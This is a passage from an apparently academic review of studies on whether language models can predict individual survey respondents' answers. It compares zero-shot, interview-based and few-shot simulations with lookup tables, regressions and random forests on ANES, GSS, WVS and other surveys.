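Both of ChatGPT's errors make the required sample seem smaller than it is. The exaggerated increase shrinks the estimate by a factor of 2.6 and the narrow spread shrinks it by a further factor of 3.8, so it is almost ten times too small. A researcher who relied on these figures and interviewed 33 partisans, expecting a 99% chance of detecting the real increase, would have less than a 30% chance.

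The example also shows why a good match on averages can still lead to wrong conclusions. ChatGPT's gap between the parties was about 60 degrees, and the human gap was about 55. That five-degree error is large compared with the eight-degree change since 2012, which is the subject of the study.

### Changes in the prompt and in the model

Bisbee and colleagues tested which parts of the profile ChatGPT had used. They collected the ratings again with two shorter prompts, one containing only the demographic facts and the other only ideology, party, registration and political interest. By mean absolute error, the political prompt did as well as the full one. The demographic prompt did much worse on the parties, liberals, conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims. For the other racial and religious groups, the choice of prompt made little difference.

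Seven ideologies, three parties, two registration statuses, five levels of interest and two years allow only 420 different political prompts. ChatGPT therefore received at most 420 distinct political profiles for 7,530 people, and adding age, race, gender, education, income and marital status barely improved its predictions. For a respondent like the 58-year-old woman in the first section, the prediction would have depended mostly on the words "independent" and "slightly conservative".

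The ratings also changed over time. To test this, Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023 on 1,440 invented profiles, which combined four ages with different races, genders, incomes, levels of education and parties. The June ratings were slightly less extreme than the April ones. Regressing June on April gave a slope of 0.93, where 1 would mean no systematic change. Random variation between runs also flattens such a slope, and a placebo test with random draws from the April data gave much the same result. The change was much larger in July, when the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler.

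OpenAI had updated the default GPT-3.5 model on June 25, between the second and third runs. Further training on human feedback may have made ChatGPT less likely to express dislike, or OpenAI may have trained the new version on different text, but outsiders could not find out which. The old version was available only until September 2023, so nobody can repeat the original study exactly. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that studies of synthetic respondents still usually report results for only one version of each model.

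An open model avoids the problem of silent updates, because a researcher can store the weights. Bisbee and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with one, Falcon-40B-Instruct, although running it required scarce and expensive hardware. They also tried GPT-4 in July 2023, but to save money they collected a single answer per respondent and asked only about Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives. So they could not tell whether GPT-4's answers had a more realistic spread for racial and religious groups, where GPT-3.5 had done worst.

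Predictions were often less accurate for other surveys than for the ANES thermometers. One test used questions about the government's role in the economy and limits on protest, taken from a 2016 international survey. Its profiles gave age, marital status, gender, education and country, but not party or ideology. The drop in accuracy may therefore be due partly to the less detailed profiles and partly to the unfamiliar questions.

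### Newer models against simple baselines

The comparisons so far mostly concern how well models reproduce the distribution of answers. Chen and colleagues provide the most direct test of individual accuracy against baselines. They tested four chat-tuned models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) on ten questions from the GSS and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, corruption and immigration. None of the questions was a thermometer, but many of the WVS questions have a ten-point scale.

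The researchers gave each model a list of facts about a real respondent. For the GSS, these were age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. For the WVS, they were age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. In one prompt, the researchers asked the model to "predict how this specific person would answer" and to return a single option. In the other, they asked for the probability of each option and counted the most probable one as the prediction. They sampled about 100 respondents per question and ran every prompt twice.

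| Correct answers (%) | GSS, single answer | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answer | WVS, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 26.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 50.9 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9 | 58.2 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| Demographic lookup | 58.9 | 58.9 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

No model beat the lookup table on either survey, let alone the logistic regression. On the GSS, most differences from the lookup table were not statistically significant. On the WVS, every model was clearly worse, by 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points with the single-answer prompt. The probability columns overstate the performance of two models because they leave out answers that the software could not read. On the WVS, the software could not read 85% of the small Llama model's answers and 40% of Haiku's.

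The WVS gap looks much smaller on measures that give credit for near misses. Averaged over the questions, Llama 3.3 70B was wrong by 1.83 scale points and the lookup by 1.74. The lookup had a slight handicap on this measure because it returned the most common answer and not the median. Log loss was also close, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 giving the true WVS answer a probability of about 15% (a geometric average) and the lookup about 16%. The lookup's lead was wider on the Brier score, at 0.74 against 0.81. It won on every measure, but much of its lead in exact matches probably came from capturing which numbers people in each country tend to choose. For a thermometer, where almost nobody expects an exact match, the more relevant figure is Llama's absolute error, which was about 5% higher than the lookup's.

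More capable models did not always predict better. The larger Llama model did much better than the smaller one on the GSS, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than the cheaper Haiku when the models gave single answers. Like GPT-3.5, the newer models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Their predictions still depended on details that should not matter. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the list of facts as a sentence, about 9% of the two Claude models' GSS answers changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they reran the same prompt.

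### Inputs that nearly give away the answer

High accuracy in a zero-shot test may come from a single item in the profile. In *Are Large Language Models (LLMs) Good Social Predictors?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) revisited the field's best-known success, Argyle and colleagues' prediction of ANES respondents' votes. The original profiles contained ten items, including party and ideology. Both are very closely associated with the vote in the 2016 data, with a Cramér's V of 0.86 for ideology and 0.76 for party, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Yang and colleagues call such items shortcuts. They had GPT-3.5 predict the vote with and without them, and did the same with a random forest trained on 80% of the respondents.

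The vote was almost evenly split, with 51.9% for one candidate, so the proportionate reduction in error (PRE) is easy to calculate from the reported figures.

| Predictor | Accuracy, all ten items | PRE | Accuracy without party and ideology | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 90.8% | 0.81 | 61.6% | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 90.3% | 0.80 | 69.2% | 0.36 |

It would be unfair to conclude from the first row that the original result was an illusion. Party is a legitimate item in a profile, most surveys collect it, and any predictor gets worse when it loses its best information. The comparison between the rows is more revealing. With party and ideology in the profile, GPT-3.5 equaled the trained forest, since both needed only the obvious rule that Republicans vote Republican. Without them, the task was to combine many weak clues, such as church attendance, age and state, and the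 forest pulled ahead by almost eight points. (Yang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, and it puts GPT-3.5 ahead in the harder task. That is difficult to square with the accuracies, which for an even two-way vote imply kappas of roughly 0.23 for GPT-3.5 and 0.38 for the forest.)

Thermometer ratings of parties and politicians are weak tests of a model for the same reason. A model can predict that a strong Democrat will rate the Democratic Party at 85 using only the respondent's party identification and the rule that partisans rate their own party highly. Ratings of the police, big business or scientists are better tests because no single item in the usual profile determines them.

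Yang and colleagues then built a test with no shortcuts, in which six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, predicted nine answers from seven demographic facts about each of 4,941 American respondents from the Gallup World Poll. The questions covered internet access, friends, the economy, charity and approval of the country's leadership. Because the answers to some questions were very lopsided, they scored the models with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance, in percent, that a predictor ranks a random person who said yes above a random person who said no, so guessing scores 50.

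On seven of the nine questions, all six models scored exactly 50. Their highest score was 60.9, for Gemini Pro on the state of the economy. A random forest trained on other respondents did much better and reached 95 on internet access.

A program that gives everyone the same answer scores exactly 50. That is a poor result, but it does not prove that the models failed to distinguish between people. About 92% of the respondents had internet access, so "yes" was the best guess for nearly everyone, including most people over 80. A model may have assigned older respondents a lower probability of "yes" and still answered "yes" every time. Asking for probabilities would have been a fairer test.

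### The fairness of comparing zero-shot models with trained baselines

Trained baselines have an advantage because they use other people's answers to the target question. The GSS lookup table in Chen and colleagues' study used about 4,300 answers per question, while the language models were given none, so a defender of zero-shot prediction could call the comparison unfair.

The complaint is justified as far as it concerns the models' knowledge, since losing to a regression does not show that a model lacks knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 0.2 percentage points of the lookup table without any solved examples, which is arguably impressive. But the regression is still the better tool for a researcher who has the answers, because it is also cheaper and gives the same result every time.

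A more informative comparison would measure how many people's answers a regression needs to match the zero-shot model. The researcher would train the regression on 25 people, then 50, then 100, and note where it overtakes the model. Park and colleagues' decision trees improved rapidly at first, which suggests that a small sample can be enough. If the regression needs only 100 people's answers to match the model on a given question, a small pilot survey would replace the model.

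Other baselines need no survey answers. One is to predict 50 for everybody. Another is a rule of thumb that a political scientist could write down in five minutes, such as 80 for a person's own party, 20 for the other party and 60 for most social groups. The rule isn't fitted to survey data, so it is a fair comparison for a zero-shot model, and a model that can't beat it hasn't shown any special knowledge. Bisbee and colleagues' result with the political prompt suggests that the rule would compete well with a model on the most partisan targets.

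Without training data, a zero-shot model cannot adjust for a sample that gives high ratings in general, so an error that is the same for everyone is understandable. Errors in ranking people are harder to excuse, because ranking depends on the broad social knowledge that is supposed to make language models useful. The models that Suchecki and Florès tested fell short on ranking. Their predictions correlated with the real answers much less than the profile could have supported.

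Zero-shot models have also had some survey data in their training, though it is unknown which surveys. The GSS, the ANES and the WVS are public, and so are many articles that report their results. Chen and colleagues used only GSS waves from 2016 onward to limit this overlap, but they acknowledge that the models' training data may have included some of the responses.

This matters most for new questions, the main use for zero-shot prediction. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns compared simulated and real poll results for the survey company Verasight. On two questions pollsters ask constantly, the simulation came close to a real poll: within 2.1 percentage points on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was wrong by up to 12.8 points. Verasight sells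 surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the figures are for whole populations, not individuals. Still, they fit the suspicion that models do best on familiar questions, where simulation is least needed.

### Tests of more recent models

Upgrading the model has not reliably solved these problems. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* compares simulated responses with a survey of 1,500 American adults. The company switched to GPT-5, let it reason before answering, and added voter turnout and one attitude to the profiles, but accuracy did not consistently improve and sometimes fell. The simulated result for one immigration question was wrong by 11.3 percentage points.

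Few studies have tested 2026 models on feeling thermometers. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,205 ratings from the 2020 ANES. The ratings were of Jews, the police, transgender people and scientists, and left out the partisan targets that are easy to predict. The paper does not report error separately for these ratings, so it does not establish how accurately the newest models predict them. The respondents were also unusual, because the researchers chose only people who had written at least 100 words in answer to open questions.

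Chidichimo and colleagues' results on other scales suggest that the narrow spread persists. In British data from the European Social Survey, people used all eleven points of a 0-to-10 question about immigration, but GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10. All nine models left out some answers that people had given. On a set of personality questions with six options, between 38% and 70% of a model's answers would have had to change to match the human distribution, compared with about 5% for a control that drew answers at random from other people's responses. The control used human data, so the earlier objection applies here too. Some of the models might also have done better with extended reasoning, which the researchers switched off wherever they could.

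The profile limits how accurate even a perfect model can be. Yang and colleagues give the example of married men in the Gallup data who were between 30 and 60, with higher education, full-time jobs, middle incomes and homes in the suburbs of large cities. About 60% of them said they had not given money to charity in the past month, so a model given only this profile can't be right about more than roughly 60% of them. On Chen and colleagues' GSS questions, four very different methods (a lookup table, a regression, a random forest and the best language models) all scored between 58% and 62%. That is probably close to the highest accuracy possible from seven facts about a person, and a stronger model given the same facts could gain only a few points.

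## Prediction from a person's other answers

Seven facts about a person allow only about 60% accuracy, but adding more information to the prompt can improve the prediction. The most useful additions are usually the person's other attitudes. For example, a 58-year-old woman with a middle income might rate Kamala Harris anywhere from 0 to 100, because Americans of that age and income vary widely in their politics. If the prompt adds that she rated the Democratic Party at 10, a rating of 80 for Harris becomes very unlikely.

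A person's rating of a political party comes from much the same feelings as their rating of its leader, and from the same habits in using the rating scale. Age and income, by contrast, shape attitudes only indirectly, through experiences that people of the same age and income may not share.

The benefit depends on how closely the known answer correlates with the rating to be predicted. If the correlation is r and the ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the best straight-line prediction has this error:

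RMSE = σ√(1 − r²)

Suppose ratings of Harris have a standard deviation of 30 degrees. If age and income together correlate with these ratings at 0.2, knowing both reduces the prediction error only from 30 degrees to 29. If the party rating correlates with them at 0.85, knowing it reduces the error to 16.

Most other answers are less informative than that, but a prompt can contain several. Take the simplest case, in which every pair of answers, including the one to be predicted, has the same correlation ρ. The share of variance that k known answers explain is then:

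R² = kρ² / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

| Known answers (ρ = 0.4, σ = 30) | Variance explained | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 27.5 |
| 3 | 27% | 25.7 |
| 10 | 35% | 24.2 |
| 500 | 40% | 23.3 |

The first few answers provide most of the predictive power, and later ones mostly repeat information from the earlier ones. R² never exceeds ρ, however many answers are used. With a ρ of 0.1, 500 answers explain less than 10% of the variance, while a single answer that correlates with the target at 0.5 explains 25%.

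These formulas describe a regression fitted to survey data. A zero-shot language model is given no such data, so it has to learn from its training text that people who dislike a party usually dislike its leader, and roughly how strong that link is.

### When the known answer gives the prediction away

Another answer can be a shortcut, just as party and ideology were for predicting votes. In the extreme case, the prompt contains the person's answer to the same question from an earlier survey, and a program that copies it will be right whenever the person gave the same answer both times. Many surveys also ask nearly the same thing twice. ANES, for example, has had people rate both the Democratic Party and Democrats as people, and a model given one of these ratings can predict the other with hardly any knowledge of politics.

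A researcher can check for this by adding another baseline that copies the person's answer to the most similar known question. If copying the party rating misses the leader's rating by 12 degrees on average and the model misses by 11, the model's knowledge has reduced the average error by one degree.

Another safeguard is to remove near-duplicates before the test. Park and colleagues, who gave a model long interviews with the people it was simulating, compared all 54,694 pairings of an interview question with a GSS question. A language model flagged pairs with the same meaning, people reviewed them, and the researchers dropped 27 GSS questions from the interview test. They found no synonymous pairs among the GSS questions themselves. But two questions can differ in meaning and still have answers that nearly determine each other.

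### A test on Taiwanese voters

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a telephone survey of 1,206 people taken after Taiwan's January 2024 elections. Each model received a respondent's demographic profile and answers to 28 questions, and had to predict the same person's answers to 14 others. The researchers chose both sets of questions in advance, and each predicted question had at least one related question among the 28. For trust in the executive branch, for example, the related questions were about trust in other institutions.

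The researchers compared three open language models with a logistic regression and a random forest. The regression and the forest learned from about 960 other respondents' answers to the target question, while the language models saw no solved examples. The language models' prompts did include the overall distribution of answers to each question, so the models could have found the majority answer there.

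| Predictor | Facts about the person | Information from other people | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | none | most common answer | 46.6% | not reported |
| Logistic regression | five demographic items | about 960 respondents | 47.0% | 1.35 |
| Gemma3 27B | demographics and 28 answers | distribution of answers | 47.6% | 1.29 |
| gpt-oss 120B | demographics and 28 answers | distribution of answers | 51.3% | 1.16 |
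| Qwen3.5 27B | demographics and 28 answers | distribution of answers | 52.1% | 1.17 |
| Random forest | demographics and 28 answers | about 960 respondents | 58.3% | 0.95 |

The regression's result suggests that demographics were almost useless here, which is surprising because one of the five items was party identification. Adding the 28 answers coincided with a gain of 11.3 points, though some of the gain may come from switching to a more flexible method. Ku and colleagues did not run a forest on demographics alone. They also did not run the language models without the 28 answers, so their study does not show how much the answers helped the models.

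The best model, Qwen, is described as reaching roughly 90% of the forest's accuracy. This ratio has the same flaw as dividing by the retest figure, because always guessing the majority answer already reaches 80% of the forest's accuracy. Qwen improved on the majority answer by 5.5 points and the forest by 11.7, so Qwen achieved a little under half of the forest's gain.

Three of the predicted questions used a scale from 0 to 10, and two of those closely resemble feeling thermometers. They asked how much people liked the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which then held the presidency, and Hou Yu-ih, the candidate of the rival Kuomintang. On average, the language models matched 29.5% of the party ratings and 24.7% of the candidate ratings exactly, compared with 40.8% and 33.4% for the forest. Random guessing among the eleven options would match about 9%. The models also reproduced the spread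 of the party ratings well. The standard deviation of their predictions was between 83% and 109% of the real one, so language models do not always produce the narrow range of ratings that Bisbee and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

The third question asked people to place themselves between independence for Taiwan and unification with China. The forest was right 56.1% of the time and the models only 23.3%. The forest could score that high on an eleven-point scale only if answers cluster on a few numbers, and it probably learned which ones. Ku and colleagues considered another explanation for the gap, that safety training makes models hedge on a sensitive subject. They tested versions of the models with the tendency to refuse removed. On this question, Gemma's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 18.5%, but gpt-oss's fell from 28.2% to 18.6%. Over all the questions, none of the altered models did better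 than the original.

### Links between unrelated subjects

A model could do fairly well in Taiwan by finding the most similar known question and giving a similar answer. Predicting a person's view of guns from their view of the climate would take more knowledge. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, tested whether GPT-4o could do this. They asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements on a five-point scale. Agreement that the government should prioritize climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society, although the two statements share almost no words or subject matter.

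In the first test, Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o one answer from an imaginary person and asked for that person's answer to another statement. They repeated this for every pair of statements and every possible answer, which took 20,160 prompts. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the given and predicted answers. These correlations tracked the human ones closely (r = 0.80), and almost as closely among pairs with dissimilar wording (r = 0.77).

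GPT-4o's predictions reflected which attitudes go together, but the correlations were far too strong, with most near −1 or 1. This is partly because each correlation was calculated from five prompts, and for each prompt the model gave essentially its single most likely answer. If those answers rise steadily with the answer given in the prompt, the correlation is close to 1 even when the model's probabilities imply a weak link. Real people who gave the same first answer would have differed on the second, which would have weakened the correlation.

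In the second test, GPT-4o predicted an individual participant's answer to a target statement from three or eight of their real answers to other statements, with no demographic facts. Ma and Powell chose the other statements in two ways. One set contained the statements most similar in wording to the target, as measured by a program that turns sentences into numerical vectors. The other set excluded similar statements and contained those whose answers correlated most strongly with answers to the target among the participants. Ma and Powell also trained random forests on the participants' answers to estimate how much could be predicted from each set.

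| Known answers | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 similar | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 similar | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 dissimilar | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 dissimilar | 41.9% | 45.5% |

Eight answers on other subjects raised accuracy about 12 percentage points above the 29.4% expected from guessing. Going from three answers to eight added less than two points for either set.

Ma and Powell also looked at the statements for which the forest did better with the dissimilar set. A model that only matched wording should do worse with that set. GPT-4o did slightly better, by 0.8 points with three answers and 1.4 with eight, which suggests that it can use some links between distant subjects. The forest gained more, 3.4 and 2.5 points, but Ma and Powell chose the statements using the forest's own results. The comparison therefore favors the forest and is weak evidence that GPT-4o used only part of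 the available information.

### Which answers to include

Because prediction depends mostly on a few answers, the choice of answers matters. *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) compares three groups of information about respondents to the 2020 ANES. The demographic group includes age, race, income and health insurance. The attitudinal group includes party, ideology, trust in the media and the importance of religion. The moral group includes views on the death penalty, discrimination and the deportation of children. Gemma3 12B, a small open model, and a random forest trained on two-thirds of the respondents each predicted opinions on ten topics from every combination of the three groups.

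The study reports F1-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often a predicted answer is right with the share of people who gave that answer that the model finds. On most topics, the model did best with attitudinal or moral information, or both. For climate change, it scored 0.59 with one item from each group and 0.70 with all the attitudinal and moral items. On gun regulation, it scored 0.33 below the forest with demographics alone, but 0.08 below when each used its best combination of groups. Here, the model apparently depended more than the forest on information about people's politics.

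The result is less striking because "demographics" here exclude party and ideology. Much of the gain from adding attitudes may come from party, which most researchers already include in the profile. More information also did not always help. On same-sex marriage, the model scored 0.68 with three items it had chosen itself and 0.66 with its best full group.

Letting the model choose the items seems attractive because it requires no survey data. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared this with simpler methods, using four surveys from the United States and Germany and six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 20 questions per survey, they described respondents with five items. They selected these by correlation with the target question, importance in a random forest, similarity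 of wording, how much people's answers varied, or asking the model in one of two ways.

Plain correlation worked best for choosing items, and the forest's importance scores also beat both ways of prompting the model. The models' choices were also inconsistent: even Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent, made its most common choice for a question in only 58% of runs on average. The ability to use a person's answers is apparently different from the ability to choose which answers to ask for.

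Fröhling and colleagues measured only how well the predictions matched the population's distribution of answers, so a different method might predict individuals' answers best. Selection by correlation also requires people's answers to the target question. The prompt is still zero-shot, but the procedure as a whole has learned from human data, as it did with Ma and Powell's dissimilar set. For a new target, a researcher would need a pilot survey or an older survey with a similar question.

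The items helped most on questions that divide people. The models matched the population better on questions where nearly everyone agrees when they had no description of the respondent, but did better on contested questions when they had one. If 95% of people give the same answer, the model's default is often right, and further detail can lead it to wrongly predict an exception.

### Simulations built from interviews

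A researcher can also give the model everything known about a person instead of a few chosen items. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each participant for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and generated its own follow-up questions. The script ranged from "Tell me the story of your life" to questions about race and policing. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript in the prompt and asked the model to answer as that person.

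In the first version of the study, from 2024, GPT-4o matched participants' answers on 68.9% of the GSS questions. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81.3% of the time. Dividing 68.9% by 81.3% gives a normalized accuracy of 85%, which became the study's best-known result. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and drops the questions that overlapped with the interview.

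| Information in the prompt | Raw accuracy | Divided by retest (79.5%) | From most common answer (0) to retest (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, including ideology | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Adding an interview to political information improves the model's predictions by nine points, which is a large gain for this literature. With the interview, the model performs about halfway between a constant guess and the consistency of the person's own answers.

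In the first version, from 2024, interviews appeared clearly better than survey answers for prediction, with normalized accuracies of 85% and 76%. In the current version, the two are equal. The higher score for survey answers may reflect easier predictions as well as a better model. Park and colleagues first withheld all the survey answers in the same category as the question being predicted. They now withhold only the questions being asked, so the model can use the answers to the most closely related questions.

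Park and colleagues found that participants had already stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten during the interview. For about four in ten, the interview offered a basis for inferring the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews helped most with questions on work, religion, class and well-being, while survey answers helped most with attitudes. For feeling thermometers, a short list of related ratings is therefore probably a better use of time and money than a two-hour interview, for which participants received $60 together with the first round of surveys and games. Much of each interview was also redundant, since removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

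Richer information also made the simulated sample more realistic. The standard deviation of the answers was 70% of the real one with demographics alone, and 87% with interviews and survey answers. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, so the simulated people were less like party stereotypes. Their attitudes were still too consistent with their ideology, since the correlation among the real participants was only 0.26.

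Three members of the team have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, and a fourth owns part of it. A fifth co-founded another company in the field. The team designed the study and collected the data before its members founded either company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Digital twins on new questions

A simulation of a specific person built from detailed records is often called a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much less favorable conclusion. They started from a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had answered more than 500 questions, and invited these people back for 19 new studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. They gave GPT-4.1 all of each person's earlier answers and had it predict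 the new ones.

Peng and colleagues defined accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the width of the scale. An accuracy of 0.75 would mean an average error of 25 degrees on a feeling thermometer. They calculated correlations across people for each outcome separately.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Same error on a 0–100 scale | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random numbers, no model) | 0.629 | 37 | 0.001 |
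| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 27 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 25 | 0.145 |
| Everything, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 25 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts did not significantly improve accuracy. It did improve the correlation, but at 0.197 the predictions still accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people. Noise in the human answers can't explain the low correlation, because even if those answers were as unstable as the 1979 thermometer ratings, Spearman's correction would raise it only to 0.24. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. The best setup tested, GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off, reached a correlation of 0.232. Correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others.

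They describe five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer to predictions from demographics alone than to the answers of the real people.
- **Representation bias.** The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
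- **Ideological bias.** The twins had more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of technology.
- **Hyper-rationality.** The twins knew facts that people did not know and made fewer of the usual errors of judgment.

Part of the evidence for the first distortion is that the twins were closer to the model's default answers than to the people they represented, but this would be true of many good predictors. In the earlier example, a profile explains 40% of the variance in ratings with a standard deviation of 30. The best possible predictions then differ from the overall mean by about 19 degrees and from the real ratings by about 23, so they are also closer to a constant than to people. The low correlations are stronger evidence of failure because they do not depend on how widely the predictions spread.

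The twins probably did so much worse than Park and colleagues' simulations mainly because the answers the model was given were less related to the ones it had to predict. More than half of the 500 questions came from personality tests, and many of the rest measured cognitive ability or economic preferences. Few of those answers are likely to correlate strongly with opinions on hiring algorithms. Park and colleagues predicted GSS answers from other GSS answers, or from an interview about the person's life and opinions. When they repeated some of Peng and colleagues' tests on their own data, simulations built only from demographics matched a generic simulation more often (75%) than the real person (61%). With interviews and survey answers, the simulations matched the real person more often (73%) than the generic simulation (64%).

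### High accuracy with low correlation

In an earlier test with the public dataset, on questions held back from the original survey, the twins were 72% accurate, or 88% after dividing by people's own consistency. A normalized accuracy of 88% can easily occur alongside a correlation of 0.2.

Suppose that ratings of the police follow a bell curve around 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and that a model predicts 70 for everyone. Its average error is 8 degrees, so its accuracy on Peng and colleagues' measure is 0.92. If ratings from the same people a few weeks apart correlate at 0.66, they differ by 6.6 degrees on average, so people's earlier ratings predict their later ones with an accuracy of 0.93. Dividing the model's accuracy by this figure gives a normalized accuracy of about 98%, even though the model doesn't distinguish between people. The model's accuracy is high before the division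 because most people give similar ratings, and the division removes most of the remaining shortfall.

Correlation can also improve much more than accuracy. One of the 164 outcomes was how much people felt a lack of control. When the twins were given all of a person's earlier answers rather than only demographics, the correlation between their predictions and people's actual answers rose from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins had become much better at ranking people but still misjudged the level of their answers. An improvement like this would help a researcher find out who dislikes the police most, but would do little to help predict each person's rating.

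The two teams' correlations are not comparable either. Park and colleagues calculated their 0.83 for personality within each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across different people on the same question, which is a harder test.

### A Dutch panel with years of earlier answers

Both of these projects collected data to build simulations. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead used existing records from the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years on subjects from health to politics. For 500 people at a time, the researchers gave a model information collected before 2023 and had it predict answers from 2023 onward.

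The panel repeats its core questions regularly, so a prompt could have contained last year's answer to the same question. Jia and colleagues avoided this by predicting answers to core questions only from one-off surveys, and answers to one-off surveys only from the core. They compared four kinds of prompt. The first had 34 background facts about the person, and the second added a summary of the person's earlier answers, written by GPT-5.4. The other two also added the earlier answers most relevant to the questions being predicted, which a program selected by shared words for one prompt and by similar meaning for the other.

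| Exact matches, core questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 48.6% | 51.5% |
| With summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 49.7% | 52.8% |
| With answers found by shared words | 52.9% | 51.0% | 53.6% |
| With answers found by meaning | 53.1% | 51.0% | 53.4% |

Adding years of earlier answers to background facts improved the models' predictions by two to two and a half points. This gain is closer to the twins' result than to Park and colleagues' gain of nine points or more, and the reason may be similar, since the design kept the closest questions out of the prompt. It is also unclear whether the models were better than a simple rule, because the baseline was GPT-5.4 without personal information, and the comparison didn't include the majority answer or a regression.

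The earlier answers helped more with matching the overall distribution. GPT-5.4's average distance from the human distribution (0 is a perfect match) was 0.53 with no information, 0.38 with background facts and 0.31 with earlier answers retrieved by meaning. The match was closest for family, politics and values, and religion, and worst for personality and social life. But when Jia and colleagues sorted the real and simulated respondents into groups with similar answers, the two groupings had almost nothing in common in nearly every setup.

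The models were most accurate on questions that nearly everyone answers alike and for people whose answers were typical. This is consistent with Fröhling and colleagues' finding that personal details help most on contested questions, because a model can be less accurate on those questions and still gain more from extra information. Jia and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the number of answer options rose, although they excluded numerical scales such as thermometers from that test.

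## Few-shot prompting with other respondents as examples

Few-shot prompting shows a language model a few other respondents' profiles and ratings, a small share of the information that regressions and random forests learn from. It requires no training, and a pilot survey of a few dozen people would supply plenty of examples. Two research teams have tried this on ANES thermometers, both with models that are now old, and got opposite results.

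Some researchers use "few-shot" for examples that come from the same respondent rather than from other respondents. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), the "few-shot examples" are up to three answers that the model has already generated for the same simulated respondent.

### What a model can learn from solved examples

The few-shot prompt for the 58-year-old woman in the first section contained two examples, a strong Democrat who rated labor unions at 85 and a strong Republican who rated them at 40. A model can use such examples to learn the form of the answer, where ratings of unions usually fall, and how ratings vary with respondents' profiles. Some of these take far more examples to learn than others.

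Two examples are enough to show that the answer should be a whole number with no other text, usually a multiple of five. This matters most for a base model, because nothing else in the prompt leads it to write a number and stop. A chat-tuned model can follow an instruction instead, and examples may even make it less accurate. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) tested both kinds of model on questions like the one in its title, which the models answered on a rating scale. In one experiment, the five solved examples showed how to use the scale but differed slightly from the questions that followed. Removing them raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points for three chat-tuned models and lowered it by 4 to 13 points for all but one of the base models.

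Learning where ratings usually fall takes more examples. Suppose Americans rate unions at 58 on average and a model's zero-shot predictions average 48. Including real ratings in the prompt could correct the model's low predictions. But if ratings have a standard deviation of 30, the average of k randomly chosen ratings has a standard error of 30/√k. That is 13 degrees for five examples and 3 degrees for a hundred, so five people's ratings could easily make unions look unpopular.

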